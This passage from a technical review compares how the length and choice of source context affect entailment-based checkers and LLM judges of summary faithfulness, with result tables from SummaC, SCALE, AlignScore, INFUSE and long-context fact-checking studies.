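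Sentence-level checking also did better than summary-level checking in Glover and colleagues' tests when the source context was the whole article, with an average balanced accuracy of 76.4% against 72.3% over six datasets. About 90% of this gain comes from two datasets: balanced accuracy rose from 59.3% to 76.2% on CoGenSumm and from 78.7% to 84.0% on SummEval. It barely changed on XSumFaith or FactCC's dataset, as expected, since almost all the texts to be checked there are already single sentences. On the other two datasets, the gains were below 2 points. The average gain therefore understates how much splitting can help with summaries of several sentences, but it also depends heavily on CoGenSumm. Splitting sentences into smaller pieces brought no further improvement in these tests.

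The ranking changed again when Glover and colleagues measured correlation with human scores on FRANK. When the VitaminC model scored single summary sentences, the top-K context had the highest Pearson correlation (0.37, against 0.35 for single article sentences and 0.34 for the whole article), but single article sentences had the highest Spearman correlation. With RoBERTa-ANLI, the whole-article scores had a Spearman correlation of −0.04, which made them useless for ranking these summaries, while the top-K scores reached 0.30.

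Later work also favoured an intermediate context in some cases. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) reports that a small set of retrieved source sentences is enough for summaries that copy closely from the source, and that choosing suitable units is crucial when the input documents are long.

### What else differed between the experiments

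Several choices other than the unit affect how much splitting appears to help in these experiments, and the scoring formula has the largest effect. In Glover and colleagues' tests of the VitaminC model, subtracting the contradiction probability lowered performance by 0.6 points when the model compared summary sentences with the whole article, and by much more when it compared pairs of sentences. The whole article's advantage over single article sentences was therefore 6.8 points with the subtraction and 1.3 points without it. Testing only the subtracting formula would greatly overstate how much context matters.

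Glover and colleagues tuned their thresholds on separate validation data and couldn't reproduce the published SummaC-ZS result with either formula. They attribute this to Laban and colleagues' tuning on test data. It's unclear whether tuning on test data also affects the table of eight combinations. If so, the small differences there are even less reliable, but it is very unlikely to produce a gap of 14 points.

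Some units treated as single sentences also contained several. Many FRANK articles have no space after some full stops, and NLTK, the software that Laban and colleagues used to split text, fails to divide sentences there. In one passage, it returned a single block where spaCy, the software that Glover and colleagues chose, found four sentences. On average, NLTK divided a FRANK article into 16.0 units and spaCy into 20.9. The choice of splitter changed the average over the six datasets by less than half a point, but the highest Pearson correlation that Glover and colleagues obtained on FRANK, 0.39, came from the NLTK splits. The model may have benefited from receiving several sentences at once, so this result is poor evidence for using single sentences.

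Similarly, "whole article" often meant only the article's opening, because Glover and colleagues set a 500-token cap to match Laban and colleagues' tests. The articles in the benchmark average 679 tokens by Schuster and colleagues' count, and a tenth have more than 1,234. Checking sentence pairs avoids this limit, because the checker can compare a summary sentence with every article sentence in turn. Splitting therefore has an advantage unrelated to how well a model reasons about a long text. The disadvantage for whole articles is probably modest in news, where the main facts usually come first.

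### Long premises and long hypotheses

Schuster and colleagues used a more broadly trained model, SeNtLI, a version of the T5 language model trained on about 1.65 million sentence pairs from five datasets, including MNLI, ANLI and VitaminC. When they replaced Laban and colleagues' model with SeNtLI and kept the same units and rule for combining scores, balanced accuracy rose from 72.1% to 73.3%. It rose by 8.9 points on CoGenSumm but fell by 9.6 on Polytope. They suggest that the Polytope labels may count added or omitted content as an error even when it doesn't make the summary wrong.

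They also ran SeNtLI without splitting on DocNLI, a dataset of long premises and hypotheses, mostly from news. For hypotheses of at most 20 tokens, the model still did well on premises much longer than those in its training data, but it did much worse near the input limit of about 512 tokens. Beyond that limit, F1 was only 0.21. Splitting the premise into sentences and keeping the strongest score raised F1 to 0.41.

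Performance depended heavily on the length of the hypothesis. Schuster and colleagues suggest that this is because longer hypotheses tend to contain several claims, any of which could be wrong. A long source, by contrast, reduced performance mainly when it no longer fitted into the model. These tests compared different examples rather than the same text whole and in pieces, so the long hypotheses may have been harder for other reasons too.

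Based on these results, Schuster and colleagues recommend giving the model the whole premise if the hypothesis is short and the premise fits, and splitting the premise if it doesn't fit or if the user wants to see the evidence. Glover and colleagues' results with the VitaminC model support this advice, but their results with the two RoBERTa models contradict it, since those models did badly even with premises cut to 500 tokens.

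A much larger model could also handle whole texts on both sides. *TRUE* reports an average ROC-AUC of 81.5% for an 11-billion-parameter T5 that received the full source and the full generated text. SummaC-ZS, which compares pairs of sentences, averaged 81.4% on the same nine datasets. The two methods use different entailment models, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. A smaller T5 with the same training data reached only 76.8% on whole texts, so size appears to have helped.

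### Why a long premise might produce false support

Most of these results don't show whether long premises cause missed errors or false alarms. Laban and colleagues and Glover and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which doesn't separate the two. The evidence for spurious entailment, which leads to missed errors, comes from individual examples such as the Mars summary, from the F1 scores in Kryściński and colleagues' early test, and from SeNtLI's results on DocNLI. With whole documents as premises and a threshold of 0.5, SeNtLI found 80% of the supported hypotheses, but only 22% of the hypotheses it marked as supported were. Schuster and colleagues got their best results by raising the threshold to 0.95. Many hypotheses in DocNLI are also long, so long premises may not be the only cause.

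#### Training on short texts

The usual explanation is that the models were trained on much shorter premises. MNLI premises average about 28 tokens, and the average article in Laban and colleagues' benchmark is about 24 times as long. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (Mishra, Patel and colleagues, 2020) tested this explanation by turning question-answering datasets into entailment datasets with long premises. A model trained on these gave the best results reported at the time for checking the factual correctness of summaries. FactCC's success with whole articles is also consistent with this explanation. But in both cases, the training data differed from ordinary entailment data in more than length.

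The length of the training examples alone doesn't explain why some models did better than others. Premises in VitaminC average only 43 tokens, yet the VitaminC model handled whole articles well. Premises in ANLI average 80 tokens, but RoBERTa-ANLI did badly. What a model learns from its examples, or its architecture, seems to matter at least as much as the length of those examples.

Long premises do not explain every loss of accuracy on long sources. *TRUE* reports that SummaC-ZS also became less accurate when the source exceeded 200 tokens, even though its model reads one source sentence at a time. This could be because false support accumulates over many comparisons, because longer articles are harder to check, or both.

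#### Truncation

SeNtLI's drop near the input limit suggests that cutting off the end of a document hurts performance. Truncation is less convincing as a cause of spurious entailment. If the missing part contained the evidence for a true statement, the checker would be more likely to raise a false alarm. Truncation could hide an error only if the missing part contradicted the statement and the remaining text appeared to support it. It can't explain the score of 0.91 for the Mars summary, because the article was only four sentences long.

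#### Word overlap

Entailment models can also label a hypothesis as supported just because it shares words with the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested this with HANS, a set of sentence pairs generated from templates. A model that relies on word overlap treats any hypothesis made from the premise's words as supported, so it would label "The doctor paid the actor" as supported by "The doctor was paid by the actor". This shortcut usually gives the right label in MNLI, where McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples that agree with it and 261 that don't.

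Four models trained on MNLI all behaved as if they had learned the shortcut. They were nearly always right when the premise supported the hypothesis, but mostly less than 10% accurate when the shared words were misleading. BERT did better than the others on some kinds of example, but it was wrong every time the hypothesis swapped the subject and the object.

A longer premise could make this worse. An article contains more names, dates and verbs than any one of its sentences, so a false summary sentence is more likely to find all its words somewhere in it. In the Harwick library article, for instance, "Tuesdays" refers to the van and "3 March" refers to the closure, but a model that only looks for matching words would accept a statement that the library closes on Tuesdays. The effect of a longer premise is an inference, because the premises in HANS are all single sentences. The mistake about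 Malcolm Fraser's home also shows that a short premise can contain enough words to mislead a model.

*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) is the closest direct test of extra text, and it found the opposite kind of mistake. The researchers added the phrase "and true is true" five times to the end of each premise in MNLI's development data, which doesn't change what the premise supports. The accuracy of six models fell by 10 to 26 points, and wrong "neutral" verdicts rose from 33–39% of their errors to 44–76%. The padding made the models more likely to overlook real support, which would cause false alarms in a summary checker.

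This result doesn't rule out word overlap as a cause of spurious entailment, because Naik and colleagues used padding unrelated to the topic, which reduced the share of the premise that matched the hypothesis. The rest of a news article has the opposite effect because it is full of related words. When Naik and colleagues examined 100 errors by the best of these models on ordinary MNLI pairs, they attributed 29% to misleading word overlap, or a lack of it, and only 3% to a premise much longer than the hypothesis. However, those pairs were short, and the models were older than BERT.

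Different training can weaken the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues improved their models by adding examples like those in HANS to the training data. Training on VitaminC may have a similar effect, because its paired examples share most of their words but have opposite labels. That would explain why the VitaminC model worked on whole articles despite its short training premises, but neither Laban and colleagues nor Glover and colleagues tested this.

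## Experiments on how long a source passage should be

Matching single sentences can cause false alarms when the evidence is spread out, as with the library's July reopening. Pronouns can cause the same problem, as in this invented source:

> Maria Okafor became director of the Harwick museum in 2019. She had spent eleven years running the city archive.

Together, the two sentences of this source support the summary sentence "The museum's director used to run the city archive." But the first doesn't mention the archive, and the second refers to the director only as "she", so even a perfect entailment model would rate each one as neutral on its own.

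Lattimer, Chen and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to sentence pairs in *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*. A longer premise is the obvious remedy, but many entailment models handle long premises badly. Several research groups have therefore continued to check one summary sentence at a time, but looked for a better length of source passage to check it against.

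### How often evidence spans several sentences

*Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* gives real examples of the problem. In one, an entailment model gave the source sentence "He resigned from his post in order to make this appearance" a score of only 0.003 as support for the summary "A police chief resigned from his post to appear on BBC Question Time", which annotators had accepted. The source sentence alone does not identify the man or the programme.

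The same paper estimates how common such cases are. For each summary sentence, an algorithm picked the source sentences that together shared the most words with it. Between 18% and 48% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, drew on more than one source sentence. In at least half of these cases, the source sentences were too far apart to fit in a five-sentence window. They spanned 15 sentences or more in 64% of these cases for government reports and 71% for chemistry papers. Shared words are only a rough sign of support, so these figures may be too high, but they suggest that adding one or two neighbouring sentences often won't be enough.

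### SCALE and long TV scripts

Lattimer and colleagues' checker, SCALE, splits the source into long chunks, 512 tokens each by default. For each chunk and summary sentence, it asks Flan-T5, a language model trained to follow instructions, whether the chunk implies the sentence. It then turns the model's raw scores for the answers "Yes" and "No" into a probability:

$$P = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

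The highest probability among the chunks becomes the score of the summary sentence. There is no neutral option, so "No" covers both contradictions and statements missing from the chunk.

To test SCALE on long sources, Lattimer and colleagues built ScreenEval from 52 TV scripts, which average 6,073 tokens and 309 utterances. People wrote 169 of its 624 summary sentences, and the language models Longformer and GPT-4 wrote the rest. Three crowd workers judged whether each sentence was consistent with its script, and all three agreed 61% of the time. For consistent sentences, they also marked the supporting utterances, about five on average. This fits the idea that evidence is often spread out, although the instructions asked workers to try to list more than one utterance.

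| Checker | Source passage | ROC-AUC (%) | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | one sentence | 50.9 | 1,153 |
| SeNtLI | single sentences, then a selection of them | 42.2 | 12,688 |
| SCALE, base model | 512-token chunk | 69.5 | 678 |
| SCALE, large model | 512-token chunk | 76.1 | 1,991 |

The two methods built on sentence pairs did no better than guessing. QAFactEval, one of the metrics that generate questions from the summary, scored 73.5%, 2.6 points below SCALE, but took 12,132 seconds. The gap may be due to chance, because Lattimer and colleagues list labels for only 226 of the 624 sentences, and with a test set of 226 sentences each score would have a standard error of roughly four points.

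The much larger gap between SCALE and SummaC-Conv is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that longer passages are better, because the underlying models differ and SummaC-Conv may not have processed most of each script. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* reports that SummaC's code skips source sentences of fewer than ten tokens and uses only the first 100 sentences. Lattimer and colleagues used every method's default settings except for batch size. If those defaults included the two limits, SummaC-Conv left out many short lines of dialogue and everything after the first third or so of a typical script.

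#### The effect of chunk size

Lattimer and colleagues provide better evidence about length because they tested SCALE with different chunk sizes. With the large model, ROC-AUC on ScreenEval rose sharply until chunks reached about 1,000 tokens. The scores in the table come from 512-token chunks. Lattimer and colleagues justify this size partly by their calibration results on ScreenEval, so the choice was not independent of the test data, although 512 tokens did not give the best ROC-AUC.

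Longer chunks could help in two ways, which ROC-AUC doesn't separate. They are more likely to contain all the evidence for a true sentence, which prevents false alarms. They also give a false sentence fewer chances to get a high score by accident, because an average script splits into 61 chunks of 100 tokens but only 7 of 1,000.

Running time also fell sharply as chunks grew to about 1,000 tokens, since the model had fewer chunks to process. Long chunks can speed up the search for evidence too. SCALE splits the script in half, keeps the half that scores higher for the summary sentence, and repeats this until one utterance is left. For 309 utterances, that takes about 18 runs of the model instead of 309. With the large model, this search had a recall of 46% for the utterances workers had marked and took 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 34% and 35 seconds for SeNtLI.

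#### The effect on calibration

Lattimer and colleagues also measured SCALE's calibration using expected calibration error. They sorted the scores into bins, compared each bin's average score with its accuracy, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins that held more scores. On ScreenEval, the error was much higher for chunks of fewer than 400 tokens than for chunks of 500 to 1,000.

They suggest that a longer chunk gives the model more information and makes it less likely to be overconfident about a short piece of text. Taking the maximum could also produce this pattern, because the highest of 61 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 7, even if each score is well calibrated.

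SCALE was also better calibrated than SummaC-ZS on the *TRUE* benchmark, with an average error of 0.108 against 0.137. But most texts there have fewer than 512 tokens, so SCALE usually received the whole source as one chunk. A strong enough model may not need chunks even for long scripts. Given whole ScreenEval scripts, GPT-4 had a macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 78.0%. SCALE's best result was 73.9%, with a threshold chosen to suit it.

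### AlignScore's fixed chunks

AlignScore, also from 2023, uses shorter chunks. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024), it splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and compares every summary sentence with every chunk. Like SummaC-ZS, it takes the highest score for each summary sentence and then averages those scores. The underlying model is a version of RoBERTa trained on 4.7 million pairs of texts from seven kinds of task, including question answering and summarization.

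The model's input limit largely determines how long such chunks can be. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by AlignScore's developers, makes each chunk just short enough to fit into 512 tokens together with a summary sentence. A chunk of 350 tokens holds about a dozen sentences from a government report, so it can't contain all the evidence for the many summary sentences whose sources lie 15 or more sentences apart.

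Changing the model can matter as much as changing the passage. Wang and colleagues kept AlignScore's way of splitting texts but cleaned the training data, added examples with altered names and numbers, and replaced RoBERTa with DeBERTa, a newer model. The average ROC-AUC over four benchmarks rose from 79.6% to 83.1%.

### INFUSE's growing passages

INFUSE, the checker introduced in the paper on diverse summarization tasks, builds a separate premise for each summary sentence. It first ranks the source sentences by the sum of two scores, which measure how strongly each one entails the summary sentence and how strongly the summary sentence entails it. The second score helps when a source sentence supports only part of a longer summary sentence. For the line about the police chief's resignation, for example, the first score was 0.003 and the second was 0.938.

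INFUSE then adds source sentences to the premise one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and runs the entailment model after each addition. It stops when the probability of "neutral" no longer falls, and uses the entailment probability from the step before. Either stronger support or a clear contradiction can lower the neutral probability, so INFUSE can keep adding sentences in both cases.

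The table compares INFUSE with three other ways of choosing the premise. The entailment model, which Laban and colleagues also used, is ALBERT trained on MNLI and VitaminC. Scores are ROC-AUC in percent, and the last column gives the average number of source sentences that INFUSE used.

| Source | Average length (tokens) | Whole document | One sentence | SeNtLI's selection | INFUSE | Sentences used |
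|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum news | 361 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 73.6 | 73.4 | 2.7 |
| CNN/DM news | 519 | 64.4 | 74.5 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 1.8 |
| Sets of news articles | 669 | 44.8 | 50.2 | 46.6 | 53.2 | 2.0 |
| Meetings | 1,139 | 37.1 | 48.2 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 2.6 |
| Government reports | 2,008 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 2.1 |
| arXiv papers | 4,407 | 62.8 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 71.4 | 4.9 |
| Chemistry papers | 4,612 | 50.2 | 54.4 | 50.1 | 54.1 | 2.5 |
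| Average | | 58.7 | 63.8 | 62.6 | 65.8 | |

INFUSE has the best average, but it beats single sentences by only 2 points. The five sources other than XSum and CNN/DM have between 90 and 147 summaries each, so differences of a few points there could easily be due to chance.

The "whole document" column may understate how well long premises work. When a document didn't fit into the model, the researchers split it into chunks and averaged the chunk scores. A sentence with perfect support in one chunk out of ten could score as low as 0.1. SCALE and AlignScore avoid this by using the highest chunk score. On XSum, where most articles are short enough to fit, the whole document did better than single sentences.

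INFUSE's advantage seems to come more from choosing the right sentences than from varying how many it uses. A version that always used the same number averaged 65.0%, less than a point below the full system and 2.4 points above SeNtLI's selection.

### Higher scores for false statements

Extra context can also make a false statement look supported. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* tested this with summary sentences about arXiv papers and government reports that annotators had marked as wrong. The average entailment score of these summary sentences rose as the premise grew from one retrieved source sentence to ten, even though each added sentence ranked lower than the one before.

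For example, INFUSE gave an entailment score close to 1 to a summary that wrongly stated that a former Guantanamo Bay detainee had been released "from Kuwait". He was released from Guantanamo. INFUSE had selected one source sentence about his coming stay at a rehabilitation centre in Kuwait and another about the Kuwaiti government's efforts to free detainees from Guantanamo. Together, these sentences contain nearly all the important words of the summary, but they don't support it.

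A rise in scores therefore doesn't by itself show that longer passages make a checker more accurate. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* measured how scores changed when each retrieved source sentence came with zero, one or two neighbours on either side. For summaries of legal judgments, AlignScore's average rose from 0.36 to 0.52 and then 0.64, while SummaC-ZS's rose only from 0.36 to 0.39. The paper treats these increases as improvements but didn't compare the scores with human labels.

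Some of the increase probably comes from fewer false alarms. Experts wrote the summaries of the science fiction stories in the same test, so most of the summary sentences should be consistent. AlignScore gave them an average of only 0.10 with no neighbouring sentences and 0.24 with two on each side. But without false summaries to compare, we can't tell how many errors would also have scored higher.

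### Filtering the source for an LLM judge

*SIFiD* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shortens the source before passing it to an LLM judge. It scores every source sentence against every summary sentence, using either an entailment model or a measure of similarity in meaning. It keeps only the source sentences whose best score is above a threshold, along with the sentences immediately before and after them. The judge then checks the whole summary against the shortened source, so the unit being checked differs from that in SCALE, AlignScore and INFUSE.

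On Laban and colleagues' six news datasets, the entailment filter removed 61% of source sentences and the similarity filter removed 67%. With either filter, GPT-4 Turbo's average balanced accuracy rose from 78.8% to 79.9%. Nearly all of this gain came from Polytope, where accuracy rose from 66.0% to 74.4% with the entailment filter and 71.0% with the similarity filter. Over the other five datasets, the average fell by 0.4 points with the entailment filter and rose by 0.3 with the similarity filter.

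Polytope is also an unusual test, because Yang and colleagues' prompt for it asked about important omissions and unnecessary additions as well as unsupported statements. The filter tends to remove the parts of the article that the summary left out, so the judge is less likely to detect an omission. The higher score may therefore have little to do with detecting factual errors.

Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't benefit in the same way, but its average rose from 66.9% to 68.1% with the entailment filter and fell, to 66.0%, only with the similarity filter. The clearest benefit of filtering is lower cost, since GPT-4 Turbo did about as well with less than half the source sentences.

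### Whether the best length carries over

Testing one system with several passage lengths keeps the model, summaries and labels the same, unlike most comparisons between different systems. But changing the length can also change the number of passages, where they begin and end, and how much of the source the model receives.

Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) ran into the last of these problems in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* They gave a DeBERTa entailment model the opening of each news article as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis, using 2,000 examples from HaluEval, a dataset in which ChatGPT wrote the false summaries. ROC-AUC rose from 50.7% with the first 400 characters to 56.7% with 800 and 62.9% with 1,600, then fell to 57.7% with 3,200.

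The median article has 3,458 characters, so the improvement up to 1,600 characters may only reflect that the model received more of the article. The drop at 3,200 characters is more informative, because the model did worse despite having more evidence. At that length, the median premise has 629 tokens, more than the 512 the model is configured for.

Faujdar and Kadvani got a better result by splitting the whole article into 800-character chunks and the summary into sentences. Taking the maximum score over chunks and the mean over sentences gave a ROC-AUC of 68.3%, but required about twenty times as many model runs. This test doesn't show that 800 characters is the best length, because it used only one chunk size and also changed the unit being checked.

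The best lengths in these experiments differ widely. SCALE's large model did best with chunks of about 1,000 tokens from TV scripts, while Faujdar and Kadvani's model did best with about 330 tokens from the start of a news article. With the same entailment model, INFUSE used an average of 1.8 sentences for CNN/DM news and 4.9 for arXiv papers, so the useful amount of context probably depends on the type of document as well as the model.

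*Discourse-Driven Evaluation* tested the same change to the source passages with two models and several types of document. It replaced the usual chunks with segments that follow the document's structure, as identified by software that maps how the parts of a text relate to one another. Segments that were too long for the model were split further. The checked unit was still one summary sentence. These are some of the ROC-AUC results, in percent:

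| Source | AlignScore, usual chunks | AlignScore, structural segments | MiniCheck, usual chunks | MiniCheck, structural segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 77.5 | 79.5 | 78.7 | 85.2 |
| Government reports | 87.0 | 86.7 | 83.2 | 87.5 |
| Sets of news articles | 46.7 | 45.9 | 57.7 | 44.8 |
| Legal opinions | 73.5 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 69.0 |

The new segments helped MiniCheck with arXiv papers but hurt it with sets of news articles. With legal opinions, they raised MiniCheck's score by 8 points and lowered AlignScore's by 14. There are only 50 legal summaries, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. Still, there is little reason to expect a chunk size or splitting method that helps one checker to bring the same benefit with another model or kind of document, so anyone adopting one would need to test it on their own labeled examples.

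## Experiments that lengthen the source or move the evidence

Tests of chunk size can't show whether a longer source itself causes a checker to make more errors, because a longer chunk also holds more of the evidence. A cleaner experiment keeps the claim and its evidence the same and changes only the rest of the source. Most such experiments use LLM judges. These can process far more text than the older entailment models, which were trained mostly on short premises.

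Extra text could make a judge less reliable in three ways. Suppose the news item about the Harwick library is one page of a long council newsletter. The newsletter's length alone might cause errors, even if every other page is about something unrelated. The item's position might matter, if the judge makes less use of the middle pages than of the first and last. The judge might also confuse the item with a similar one. If a library in the next town closes on 10 May, the judge might accept a false statement that the Harwick library closes that day. Shortening the source would address the first problem, reordering it the second, and removing similar items the third.

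### Evidence surrounded by unrelated text

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, gave five open-weight models claims from three datasets, HOVER, FEVEROUS and ClimateFEVER, and asked the models whether the evidence supported or refuted each claim. They joined all the evidence for a claim into one block and placed it at one of 11 evenly spaced positions in filler from Wikipedia's article on llamas. The total length was about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. For comparison, they tested the claim alone, and the claim with its evidence but no filler.

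FEVEROUS is the most informative of the three datasets because evidence without filler raised accuracy there by 14 to 20 points. On the other two, it added at most 10 points, so filler had a smaller gain to reduce. The table shows accuracy on 4,000 FEVEROUS claims, split evenly between the two labels. Each range gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the four lengths.

| Model | Claim alone | Evidence, no filler | Evidence at the start | Evidence in the middle | Evidence at the end |
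|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.52–0.63 | 0.67–0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.71–0.83 | 0.79–0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.70–0.81 |

With the evidence in the middle, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.63 at 2,000 tokens and 0.52 at 16,000. The second score is close to guessing and below the 0.62 the model scored with no evidence. If the model had only overlooked the evidence, it would have fallen back on its own knowledge and still scored about 0.62, so the filler seems to have disrupted its judgment as well as hidden the evidence. The effect was even clearer on ClimateFEVER, where Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.83 with the claim alone but only 0.44 to 0.65 with the evidence four-fifths of the way through the filler.

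The position of the evidence also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B did much better when the evidence was at either end of the source than when it was in the middle. Llama-3.1-70B's performance barely dropped at any source length when the evidence came first.

A longer source doesn't steadily lower accuracy for every model. With the evidence in the middle of 16,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B scored 0.83, as good as with no filler. Its lowest score with the evidence there was 0.76, at 4,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B dipped at the same length, to 0.55, and recovered to 0.69 at 16,000. The test used 4,000 claims, so drops of this size are too large to be chance. Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that the dip may come from how these models allocate attention or from their training. All the contexts used the same filler, so the dip could also be specific to that text at that length.

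The models in this task only had to choose between "supports" and "refutes", and every claim came with relevant evidence. A summary checker also has to flag statements that the source never mentions.

### Missed errors and false alarms

For the runs with filler, Bernardelle and colleagues report only accuracy, which doesn't show whether the judges accepted false claims or rejected true ones. But these two kinds of mistake weren't always balanced. With the evidence four-fifths of the way through 16,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.33 on ClimateFEVER. A coin toss would score 0.5, so the model must have given most claims the rarer of the two labels.

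The verdicts a judge gives without evidence suggest which mistakes it would make if long filler caused it to miss the evidence. Given only the claims from FEVEROUS, Llama-3.1-70B rejected 91% of the refuted ones but accepted only 34% of the supported ones. If it missed the evidence, most of its new mistakes would therefore be rejections of supported claims. A model that tends to accept claims when it has no evidence would instead miss errors.

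In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) counted the two kinds of mistake separately. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed every error it found in answers from the RAGTruth dataset. Language models had written these answers from retrieved passages, and annotators had marked the errors in them. A smaller language model then decided whether each error the judge listed matched a marked one.

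| Source shown with the answer | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| A different question's source | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| The true source | 92.3% | 7.5 |

When Kumar and colleagues hid the true source among 2, 5 or 10 irrelevant documents, the share of errors found fell by only 2 to 5 points. Replacing the true source with an irrelevant one hurt this judge's performance much more. The judge then flagged more text overall, correct or not, and some of the extra flags happened to fall on real errors. RAGTruth's sources are short, however, so even with ten extra documents the context is modest by 2026 standards.

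### The whole source or one document at a time

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested whether checking summaries works better with the full source or with smaller parts of it. They collected eight human-labeled datasets, with sources ranging from sets of news articles to short stories and average source lengths from about 770 to 7,600 words. GPT-4o judged one summary sentence at a time, either against the full source or against each document or section separately. When it judged the parts separately, the sentence received the highest of the resulting scores. In both cases, a summary's score was the mean of its sentence scores.

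Balanced accuracy averaged 64.1% with the full source and 63.3% with separate documents. That difference is too small to matter, because repeating the test can change a result by several points. Three of the datasets have no separate documents, so the judge read the same undivided source in both conditions, yet its scores differed by 3.6 points for meetings, 1.6 for government reports and 3.9 for stories.

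The other five datasets allow a meaningful comparison. Wan and colleagues also reordered the documents in these datasets to put those most similar to the summary first, in the middle or last. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, with averages over these five datasets.

| Source | Full, original order | Full, most relevant first | Full, most relevant in the middle | Full, most relevant last | Separate documents |
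|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of news articles (MultiNews) | 52.2 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| Medical papers (PubMed) | 80.1 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.5 | 76.0 |
| arXiv papers | 57.6 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Chemistry papers | 63.4 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 59.7 | 60.6 |
| Ten articles on one event (DiverseSumm) | 57.4 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 56.5 | 53.0 |
| Average | 62.1 | 63.3 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 61.0 |

Using the full source did better than using separate documents on four of the five datasets. On MultiNews, separate documents did better by 7.8 points, but that dataset has only 90 summaries, so each score has a standard error of roughly five points.

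Wan and colleagues conclude from this experiment that the judge is sensitive to document order and uses the middle of the source less well, but it is much weaker evidence about position than the tests with llama filler. Average accuracy was lowest with the most relevant documents in the middle, but only about 1.5 points below the other two arrangements, which is no more than the variation between runs on identical text. The largest change from reordering, also 7.8 points on MultiNews, was an improvement. All three new orders raised accuracy there even though the original order was already random, which suggests chance more than a position effect.

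Even a modest weakness in the middle could matter, because Wan and colleagues also found that summaries by language models tend to be least faithful to the middle of the source. If judges are weakest there too, they would miss errors where errors are most common. The researchers recommend judging each document separately and keeping the highest verdict, which avoids any effect of order. In their experiment this cost about $80 in fees, compared with $37 for judging against the full source. It also makes false support more likely as the number of documents grows, because one mistaken verdict is enough to mark a claim as supported.

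#### Chunks of fixed length

Wan and colleagues also cut the sources of six datasets into fixed-length chunks. Average balanced accuracy was 59.6% with chunks of 1,024 tokens, about the same as the 59.4% with the full source. It was lower with larger chunks, at 53.7% for 2,048 tokens, 49.6% for 4,096 and 51.0% for 8,192.

Length alone doesn't explain these results, because the full source did not score worst. Accuracy on meeting transcripts was 64.3% with the full source but about 50% with each of the three larger chunk sizes, even though the judge should have received the same text for a typical transcript. The transcripts average about 1,250 words, so a typical one fits into a single chunk of 2,048 tokens or more. Some other difference between the runs must be responsible, so these figures are poor evidence for any particular chunk size. The models may have been mixed up, because the table's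 scores for natural document boundaries, which should be GPT-4o's, match those that the paper reports elsewhere for the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

MiniCheck's results need a similar correction. It did 1.0 point better with natural document boundaries than with its usual fixed chunks when both figures use the mean over the summary sentences. Wan and colleagues report a gap of 3.7 points (63.3% against 59.6%), but their higher figure uses the mean and their lower one uses the maximum.

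#### The effect of the combining rule

The rule for combining sentence verdicts changed the results far more than the source context did. With the full source, taking the minimum of the sentence verdicts instead of the mean raised GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on arXiv papers from 57.6% to 73.1% but lowered it on MultiNews from 52.2% to 38.1%. Averaged over all eight datasets, the two rules performed nearly equally, with 64.1% for the mean and 63.1% for the minimum.

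| Source | Annotators labeled | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | sentences | 73.1 | 57.6 |
| Government reports | sentences | 64.7 | 61.6 |
| DiverseSumm | sentences | 60.6 | 57.4 |
| MultiNews | whole summaries | 38.1 | 52.2 |
| Meetings | whole summaries | 60.5 | 64.3 |
| Chemistry papers | whole summaries | 51.4 | 63.4 |

The choice of rule made no difference on the two remaining datasets. On the other six, the minimum did better where annotators had labeled individual sentences, and the mean did better where they had labeled whole summaries. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that labels for whole summaries often track the mean more closely than the minimum. When the judge reads documents separately, the pattern holds for only four of the six.

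The size of the gain on arXiv papers is less certain. With the full source, the mean and the maximum have identical scores on every dataset, which would happen if the cut-off for the mean were so low that one accepted sentence was enough to pass a summary. A stricter cut-off might have brought the mean's scores closer to those of the minimum.

### Length by itself

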